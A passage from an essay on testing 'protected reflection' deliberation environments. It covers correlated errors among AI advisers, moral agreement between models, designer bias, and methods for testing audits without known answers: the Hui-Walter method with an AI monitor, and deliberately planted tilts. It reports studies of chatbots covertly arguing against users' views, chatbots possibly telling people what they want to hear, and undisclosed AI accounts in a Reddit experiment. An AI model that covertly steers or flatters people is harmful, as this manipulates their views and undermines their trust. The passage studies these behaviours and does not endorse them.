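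Kohli tried established statistical methods for combining the answers, but even with access to the right answers, they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)). For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

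#### Moral questions

These studies all needed right answers to count errors. For moral questions, researchers can instead check whether models agree with each other more than people do. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Two models gave the same judgment 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for two people.

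The gap between the models' agreement and people's was larger for reasons than for verdicts. When annotators judged an action wrong, they explained why by choosing from a list of principles, such as harm or broken promises. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.69 with each other, and people scored 0.42 with each other. Agreement on reasons is normally more convincing than agreement on a verdict alone. But if participants in every environment learned their reasons from similar advisers, they could agree on both without having reached either independently.

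Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report an even larger contrast between models and people. They gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, dilemmas based on 3,000 Reddit posts and recorded which values the models' choices expressed. The value profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

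This comparison exaggerates the difference. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance affected their profiles much more than the models' profiles, which averaged over thousands of answers. Two models could also have the same overall profile and still disagree about many dilemmas. The *average* human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the models, so the models may all have learned roughly what a typical person would choose. Such advisers would serve participants with unusual values worst, because changing advisers would bring them back to the same typical view.

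#### Suggestions and summaries

Participants will also ask advisers open questions, such as what they may have overlooked. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often produced similar ideas, sometimes in the same words. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

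*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this study overstates the similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues used a harder comparison, between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also passed the original study's threshold for high similarity. Pairs in the original study still passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues also didn't collect answers from people, who might well have chosen the river too.

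According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers on standard creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's did.

Designers who use AI to prepare the readings may meet the same problem before any participant arrives. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that when models judge which sentences in a text matter, they agree with one another several times more than they agree with human readers. Four teams that ask different models to shorten the same philosophy books could therefore cut many of the same passages.

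In an experiment called DeliberationBench, six language models influenced people's opinions in similar ways, so different advisers may well push participants in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the risk that a crowd of independent minds turns into a handful of correlated models. How much this shared influence affects the verdict depends on the participants, who also have their own experience, the readings and each other.

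### Designers who think alike

*Choosing Justice* covers three countries, but the Polish researchers were replicating an experiment that Frohlich and Oppenheimer designed. A protected reflection project could use a separate design team in each country and still draw them all from the same few professions, because the people most likely to apply are moral philosophers, social scientists and professional facilitators. Most of them probably believe that people settle moral questions well by reading arguments and discussing them with strangers. Few would think to include a month of farm work, prayer or conversation with elders, though many people have formed their deepest convictions that way.

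Designers may also share an opinion about the answer. Protected reflection will probably attract many teams and funders who care about the very long-term future and would answer yes themselves. They could do their best to be fair and still find the arguments for yes easier to explain.

People in the same period can also share a bias. In 1700, several committees of learned Europeans working independently would probably have agreed that women should not hold public office. Exposing that assumption would have required a committee that included women, which few people at the time would have thought of.

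### Evolved dispositions

However much the environments differ, their participants would all be human. Most people care more about their own children than about strangers, and find it hard to feel a million times more for a million people than for one. Evolution presumably explains part of both tendencies. If participants in every environment give less weight to what happens in the year 3000, such dispositions may be the reason, and changing the designers or advisers would not reveal this.

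Whether a shared human disposition counts as a bias depends on what the agreement is supposed to show. Frohlich and Oppenheimer were looking for "a general tendency in humanity", so for them it would be the finding. For a moral realist it is a serious worry, because natural selection favors dispositions that help people leave surviving descendants, and these needn't have anything to do with moral truth. Agreement between any number of environments can't settle that worry.

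If the question is only whose verdict it is, an attachment to one's children is about as much a person's own as anything can be. But participants might disown a failure to notice the difference between a thousand people and a million. The organisers could explain both tendencies to participants and ask which they want their verdict to reflect. Some would probably keep their partiality towards their children and try to correct their indifference to numbers. Others might reject both or neither.

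The design can also be the only reason an evolved disposition affects the verdict. The wish to fit in is probably one of the oldest dispositions, but it matters much more when groups discuss the question every day and vote by show of hands. If all four teams choose that format, conformity is a shared bias, because a reasonable team could have let participants think alone and answer in private. A useful rule is to treat a disposition as a design influence if some reasonable design would remove its effect, and otherwise as part of the participants.

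### Choosing environments that could disagree

Keeping the teams apart stops them from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake separately. The coordinators can lower that risk by choosing teams and environments that differ from one another.

#### Opposed designers

The coordinators could recruit some teams whose members expect to answer yes and others whose members expect to answer no, and require each team to build an environment it sincerely considers fair. If participants say yes even in the environments that sceptics built, the designers' hopes are a poor explanation of the result.

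Designers who disagree may still share many assumptions. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about which principle people would choose, but both thought about patterns of income, so a team of Rawls's followers and a team of Harsanyi's could have left out the same objection. Adding a team of Nozick's followers would have been more useful than adding a second team of Rawls's. Coordinators should therefore look for designers who disagree about the answer, and also for designers who reject the way both sides put the question.

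Agreement between environments built by opposed teams would be impressive, but using opposed teams also makes disagreement harder to interpret. If the results split along the lines of the designers' views, some teams may have pushed participants too hard in order to win, and the split might show only that designers can steer participants when they want to.

#### Different models, or none

The best models' errors are so strongly correlated that choosing advisers from different companies isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing models of different strength worked better. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much smaller open models. Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

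But the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies. A group with a weak adviser might reach a different verdict just because it received bad advice.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) looks for a way to train several accurate models from one dataset so that they rarely fail on the same cases. That would remove the need to accept weaker advisers. But the method requires defining failure, and moral questions have no agreed list of right answers to train on.

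Giving the same model different instructions takes less work. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or make an unexpected comparison, the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. An adviser given such instructions might therefore stop repeating its most common argument without adding any that every model leaves out.

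An environment with no AI is a better test of whether the AI advisers cause the agreement. It would rely on human experts, libraries and the participants themselves. But many participants will have used chatbots for years before they arrive, and some of the experts will have used them to write their talks. Participants would also get fewer answers and wait longer for them, so if they reached a different verdict, the organisers would need further experiments to find out whether the advisers had been biased or merely helpful.

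#### Removing one suspect at a time

Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied their experiment to test specific suspicions. Critics thought that talk of justice might make students choose what the researchers seemed to want, so in one version the researchers removed every reference to justice and described the task as a committee choosing rules for dividing money. In another, they credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses, because people often react more strongly to losing money than to gaining it. They also tried lower minimum incomes and higher maximum ones, to make the worst outcome more frightening. The result of 63 groups out of 81 includes these versions.

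In the earlier calculation, four yes verdicts and a 0.2 chance of shared bias gave a likelihood ratio of 3.5. A fifth yes from an environment with the same possible bias would lower the ratio to 3.3. A fifth yes from an environment that is certainly free of that bias would raise it to 10.5, and a no from that environment would lower it to 0.5. The coordinators should therefore spend money on the environment that could most easily produce a different answer.

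Changing one suspected cause at a time can miss a bias that has two causes. Suppose the advisers and the readings both favour impartiality, and either is enough to produce a majority for yes. Participants will still say yes without the advisers, because of the readings, and with different readings, because of the advisers. Each test will seem to show that the factor it changed wasn't responsible. At least one environment should therefore replace several suspected causes together, even though the organisers won't know which one was responsible if the answer changes.

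Frohlich and Oppenheimer's versions all kept the same basic list of principles. A bias that nobody suspects will survive every test that designers think of. The coordinators can ask outsiders to suggest possible biases, especially people who dislike the verdict or the idea of protected reflection. Before the results are known, they can also ask designers and critics to write down their estimates of the probability that some shared bias remains. Unanimous agreement can then multiply the odds by at most 20 for a designer who says 5 per cent, and by at most 3.3 for a critic who says 30 per cent.

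## How can a check be tested when no one knows the right moral answer?

The checks on an environment can fail. Critics may miss a slant in the readings, and participants may approve of an adviser that steered them. We would normally measure how often a check fails by trying it on cases with a known answer, or ground truth. But there are no agreed right answers to moral questions about people living a thousand years from now.

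The philosopher Sarah McGrath has described the same problem for moral experts. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, she points out that anyone can test a weather app by going outside, or a cobbler by wearing the shoes, without knowing meteorology or shoemaking. The utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard give different answers to moral questions, and people have to use their own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable. As a result, they tend to credit whoever already agrees with them, as McGrath (2023) notes in a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*. Credentials don't show who is more reliable, because highly trained philosophers disagree with one another. Ethics lacks what McGrath calls an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" (quoted in Sherman 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*).

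McGrath thinks this is a difference of degree, since people do get some feedback on their moral views. For example, if you have often disagreed with a friend and later come round to her view, you have some reason to trust her next time. Pierson and Gibert asked whether utilitarians have earned this kind of trust. Jeremy Bentham was an early advocate for taking animals seriously, and John Stuart Mill was an early defender of women's rights, so perhaps utilitarians are also right to give weight to future people. McGrath agreed that the record lends their view some support, although a fair test would compare it with the records of other traditions. But the record only looks good by the standards of today's moral opinions. An environment's record would have a further weakness, because the environment may have caused participants to come round.

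Researchers who test the moral judgment of AI systems face the same difficulty. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that 52 compared the AI's judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid volunteers or experts. They object that reasonable people may disagree about many moral questions, in which case there is no single right answer. They would rather test whether judgments are consistent and reasonable. But an adviser can be consistently slanted, and somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable.

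According to Sherman, McGrath concedes that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents' moral judgment, because many of those opponents had money at stake in the slave trade. Sherman adds that no independent check shows that money distorts moral views, but there is plenty of evidence that it distorts other views. So people can sometimes find reason to distrust a judgment without first settling the moral question. Organisers may likewise be able to test whether a check detects distortion, even if they can't test whether a verdict is right.

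### Questions with known answers

In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, called for social scientists to help test ways of teaching human values to AI systems. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people take the place of the AI systems. If the experimenters know the answer to a question and the judge doesn't, they can count how often the judge picks the right answer.

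Organisers could test an environment in the same way. They might choose 20 factual questions on which experts agree but the public doesn't, such as how long nuclear waste stays dangerous or whether extreme poverty has risen since 1990. Participants would study these questions with the same advisers, moderators and discussion groups as for the moral question. If more of them give the right answers afterwards, the environment helps people weigh evidence. Organisers could also have one adviser make a false claim, to see whether participants catch it.

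There is some reason to expect success on factual questions to carry over to moral ones. A participant who defers to the first speaker, or mistakes repetition for evidence, will probably do so on both kinds of question. McGrath's working hypothesis is that people can gain moral knowledge in all the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, and can go wrong in the same ways. If so, an environment that protects people from factual error should protect them from some moral error too.

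An environment that helps participants answer factual questions accurately could still tilt their moral verdicts. For example, an adviser's preference for simple, general principles might help participants with scientific questions, where simplicity is often a good guide, but push their moral verdicts towards impartiality. AI companies can also correct a model's factual mistakes in training far more easily than its moral ones. Two participants may agree on every fact about the year 3000 but disagree about what they owe to the people who will live then. A factual test can't show whether an adviser handles that disagreement fairly.

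A factual test is therefore better at exposing unfair environments than at confirming fair ones. Suppose 90 per cent of environments that are fair on moral questions would pass it, and so would 60 per cent of those that aren't. Passing would then multiply the odds that an environment is fair by only 1.5, while failing would divide them by four.

Some questions with checkable answers are closer to moral thinking. Organisers could ask whether a conclusion follows from a principle, or have participants explain a view they reject and let people who hold it judge the explanation. If participants who answered yes can't explain why someone might put family first, they have probably learned only one side in the environment. If they can, they understand the other side but may still have weighed it unfairly.

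### A trusted process as the yardstick

Organisers could instead compare an environment with a process they already trust. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, did this by comparing the influence of AI chatbots with that of deliberative polls. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, climate policy and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed a topic from the polls, typically for about ten minutes. The rest, a control group, talked about travel.

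Opinions tended to move in the same direction after these conversations as they had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for the proposals on both American policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no sign of it. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence is broadly desirable.

The conversations did not reproduce the polls' effect on polarisation. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the AI conversations it rose by about 0.1. That rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so discussing the proposals may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues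 suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. The chatbots resemble a deliberative poll on some results but not on others.

Participants rated the six models quite differently, although all six influenced opinions in similar ways. GPT-5, for example, scored lower than the others on most ratings of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the conversations were. This also suggests that people's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to how much it influences them.

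The comparison depends on how good the polls are. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that they have to assume another random sample of the public would not have changed its mind very differently. They also assume that opinions in the polls changed mainly for good reasons, such as new information and discussion. They say a chatbot could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, and they don't want companies to train models to match the polls.

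An even larger assumption is that another *design* would have given similar results. In Landy and colleagues' psychology experiments, a design's result was repeatable, but another team's design often contradicted it. The same could be true of deliberative polls. If the briefing papers for the climate poll favoured nuclear power, a chatbot that favoured it too would score well because it shared the papers' slant.

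A weekend poll would also be an odd standard for judging protected reflection. Organisers want participants to spend a month on the question because they expect longer reflection to be better. If the month led to a different verdict from the poll, the comparison wouldn't show whether the participants had thought more deeply, as organisers could claim, or been steered by the environment, as critics could argue.

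#### When the whole country votes afterwards

A referendum might seem a better standard, because it includes people who were never in the environment. In 2016 and 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on the constitution's ban on abortion, and its 99 members voted overwhelmingly to replace it. In the 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020) studied the assembly in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*.

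The referendum shows that the assembly's view was broadly in line with the country's, but it is little help in judging whether the design influenced the members. Most of them seem to have favoured change from the start. When the organisers first let the researchers ask about abortion, in the third weekend, 62 per cent of the members who answered were for changing the law and 9 per cent were against. In a national survey around the same time, 62 per cent favoured repeal and 23 per cent opposed it. Farrell and colleagues suspect that opponents had been less willing to join. Over the remaining weekends, undecided members moved mostly towards a more liberal position. They may have learned something or followed the majority, and the researchers say their data can't show which.

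The referendum wasn't independent of the assembly either. The assembly's recommendations influenced parliament's decision to hold it, and voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal. Farrell and colleagues see this as a sign that informed voters understood the importance of the deliberation. It could also mean that the assembly persuaded them, or that people who already favoured repeal paid it more attention. If the assembly did persuade voters, any slant in its materials could have helped produce the referendum result that seemed to confirm its recommendations.

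The assembly wanted to liberalise the law further than journalists had expected. A vote on removing the ban could not test that part of its verdict separately. And if voters had kept the ban, the assembly's supporters could have replied that the public hadn't spent five weekends studying the question. Organisers who want to use a later vote as a check should therefore state beforehand what result would count against the environment.

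### Statistics without a gold standard

Doctors often have to judge a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two imperfect tests can be enough, if doctors give both to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease.

Suppose organisers want to know how often advisers steer participants in conversation. Human critics and an AI monitor separately read 1,000 conversations from each of two environments and flag the ones that look like steering:

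| | Both flag it | Only critics | Only monitor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 128 | 112 | 172 | 588 |
| Second environment | 344 | 176 | 156 | 324 |

There are six unknowns: the rate at which each of the two tests catches steering, the rate at which each wrongly flags innocent conversations, and the share of conversations with steering in each environment. Each row of the table must add up to 1,000, so it supplies three independent numbers. The two rows together supply six, just enough to solve for the unknowns. In this example, critics catch 80 per cent of the steering and wrongly flag 10 per cent of innocent conversations. The monitor catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 20 per cent. Steering occurs in 20 per cent of conversations in the first environment and 60 per cent in the second.

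Nobody had to say which conversations contained steering, but the method relies on strong assumptions. Each test must be equally accurate in both environments, which would be false if the steering were subtler in one. And among steered conversations, as among unsteered ones, an error by one test must not make an error by the other more likely.

Two AI monitors built on the same model would break this rule badly. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree about every conversation, and the Hui-Walter equations would give both an error rate of zero. The more errors the monitors share, the more accurate they look. Adding a third environment would give nine numbers for seven unknowns, and the two spare numbers can expose some false assumptions, but not this one, because monitors that always agree would fit the equations perfectly in any number of environments.

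The equations also have a second solution, which swaps the steered and innocent conversations. There, steering occurs in 80 per cent of conversations in the first environment and 40 per cent in the second, and both the critics and the monitor flag innocent conversations much more often than steered ones. Both solutions fit the table exactly. To choose between them, organisers have to assume that the tests are better than guessing. Doctors can usually assume this safely because they know something about how the disease works.

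#### Why this doesn't work for verdicts

Applying the same method to moral verdicts would mean assuming that the environments judge moral claims better than guessing would, and that is what's in dispute. The organisers could treat two environments as the tests, have both consider a long list of moral claims, and calculate how often each accepts true claims and rejects false ones. But the equations couldn't rule out that both environments are wrong about most of the claims.

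The method also assumes that there is a correct answer to find. It sorts every claim into one of two groups, true or false, as patients either have a disease or don't. Those groups may not exist if there is no fact about whether future people count equally, or if the answer depends on each person's values. The equations could still produce precise-looking figures. They might divide the claims into those that appeal to people who like general principles and those that don't, and a careless reader could mistake this for a division between true and false.

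Steering suits the method better, provided people can agree on a definition. Organisers might define it as an adviser giving only one side's arguments when a participant asks for both. Choosing this definition involves a value judgment, but whether an adviser did this in a particular conversation is a factual question.

### Planted influence

Organisers can create their own ground truth by deliberately biasing some environments and seeing whether a check detects the bias. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays. Spada and Vreeland also planted an influence, in the form of partisan moderators, but they wanted to measure its effect rather than test a check.

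Suppose one team builds 40 environments and plants a tilt in 20 of them, chosen at random. In one, the adviser leaves out the best objection to impartiality. In another, the moderator calls more often on people who favour yes. A separate team of auditors, who don't know how many environments are tilted or which ones, inspects all 40. They flag 15 of the tilted environments and 3 of the others. They catch 75 per cent of the planted tilts, with a false alarm rate of 15 per cent.

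The reliability of a clean audit depends on how common tilts are in real environments. If organisers think 30 per cent of real environments are tilted, then out of 1,000 environments, 300 are tilted and 700 aren't. The audit fails to flag 75 of the 300 and correctly passes 595 of the 700. The probability that an unflagged environment is tilted is therefore 75 ÷ (75 + 595), or about 11 per cent. For a flagged environment, it is about 68 per cent.

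A risk of 11 per cent is a useful improvement on 30 per cent, but it grows for organisers who need several environments. If ten environments all pass the audit and their tilts are independent, the chance that at least one is tilted is about 70 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is also uncertain, because 20 environments of each kind are a small sample. The true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 53 to 89 per cent, and the true false alarm rate from 5 to 36 per cent. The probability that an unflagged environment is tilted could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 24 per cent.

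The designers of the 20 environments without a planted tilt could have tilted them by accident, so some of the three apparent false alarms might be correct. Before counting a flag as a mistake, the organisers should repair the fault that the auditors described and see whether the verdict changes.

The same approach can test the other checks. Organisers could compare how often participants in tilted and untilted environments endorse the process. Nobody has yet measured these acceptance rates for a month of reflection. Organisers could also measure how large a tilt must be for a comparison between environments to detect it. With five environments of 200 people who answer independently, a tilt that moves one environment by 10 points would produce a statistically significant difference only about half the time, even if the designs had no other influence. A tilt shared by all five would not show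 up as a difference.

#### How strong the tilts should be

A planted tilt is a fair test only if it resembles the influences that organisers worry about. The best evidence on hidden influence over a longer period comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

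Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people have to sit through a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into one.

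Protected reflection would bring people together to have long conversations about the question. A slanted adviser could be as inconspicuous as the covert chatbot and still have the participant's full attention every day. Its effect might be near 1 point, near 21 or somewhere else, and only an experiment in such a setting could measure it.

If the effect is near 1 point, organisers can't realistically detect it from verdicts. On an evenly divided question, they would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to detect a 1-point difference reliably, compared with about 90 for a 21-point difference. Auditors who read the adviser's instructions might still find the slant, but an influence this small would matter only in a very close vote.

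Organisers should therefore measure how far each planted tilt moves the verdict, as well as whether the auditors catch it. Suppose the 15 tilts they catch move verdicts by 3 points on average, and the 5 they miss move them by 12. The auditors have then caught three quarters of the tilts but only 43 per cent of the total influence. This could easily happen, because participants may also notice and resist the clumsy tilts that auditors catch.

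#### Consent

Planting a tilt means deliberately influencing people's moral views, usually without telling them how, and this can provoke strong objections. In an experiment on Reddit's debating forum r/ChangeMyView, researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with users. *How Far Did They Go?*, an analysis of the AI-written comments, reports that the experiment stopped after an ethical backlash.

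Organisers could ask for consent in general terms, telling volunteers that some environments contain a deliberate tilt and promising to reveal it at the end. But volunteers who expect a tilt will probably look for one, so an endorsement test might work better in the trial than in real use. Giving participants in real environments the same notice would make the two situations more alike. It would also be honest, because nobody can promise them an environment free of accidental tilts.

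Telling the volunteers about the tilt afterwards may not undo its effect. In Loewenstein and colleagues' work on defaults, disclosure removed only about a third of the defaults' effect. The volunteers should therefore not be the people whose verdict will guide a real decision. They should also be free to leave, and the organisers should offer them the omitted arguments and time to reconsider.

A cheaper option is to plant tilts only in documents. Auditors would inspect reading lists, timetables and advisers' instructions for environments that never open, so nobody's moral views would be at risk except perhaps the auditors'. Running 40 month-long environments for 100 people each would instead cost about €104 million at the Dutch assembly's prices. However, testing only the inspection of materials couldn't show whether participants notice a tilt or how far it moves them.

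#### Tilts that nobody imagined

People can plant only the tilts they have thought of, and auditors are likely to have thought of the same ones. Real environments also contain accidental tilts that nobody has noticed. Auditors who detect 75 per cent of planted tilts would therefore probably detect a smaller share of real ones.

Organisers can roughly estimate how much worse auditors do on unfamiliar tilts by testing them on a kind they don't expect. They could let the auditors practise on slanted readings and advisers, then plant a different kind of tilt, such as housing participants with their children or cutting off their news. If the detection rate fell from 75 to 30 per cent, an unflagged environment would have about a 26 per cent chance of being tilted, only slightly below the organisers' initial estimate of 30 per cent. Organisers could also ask outside critics to devise tilts, but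 nobody would think to plant an assumption that everyone of their time shares.

Suppose, though, that an audit catches every tilt anyone can devise and plant as a test, and finds none in the environment where 70 per cent answered yes. The organisers would have good evidence that the designers didn't steer the participants in any of those ways. But planted tilts test only whether the audit can detect steering, so the organisers still wouldn't know whether future people count equally, or whether another untilted environment would produce the same answer.
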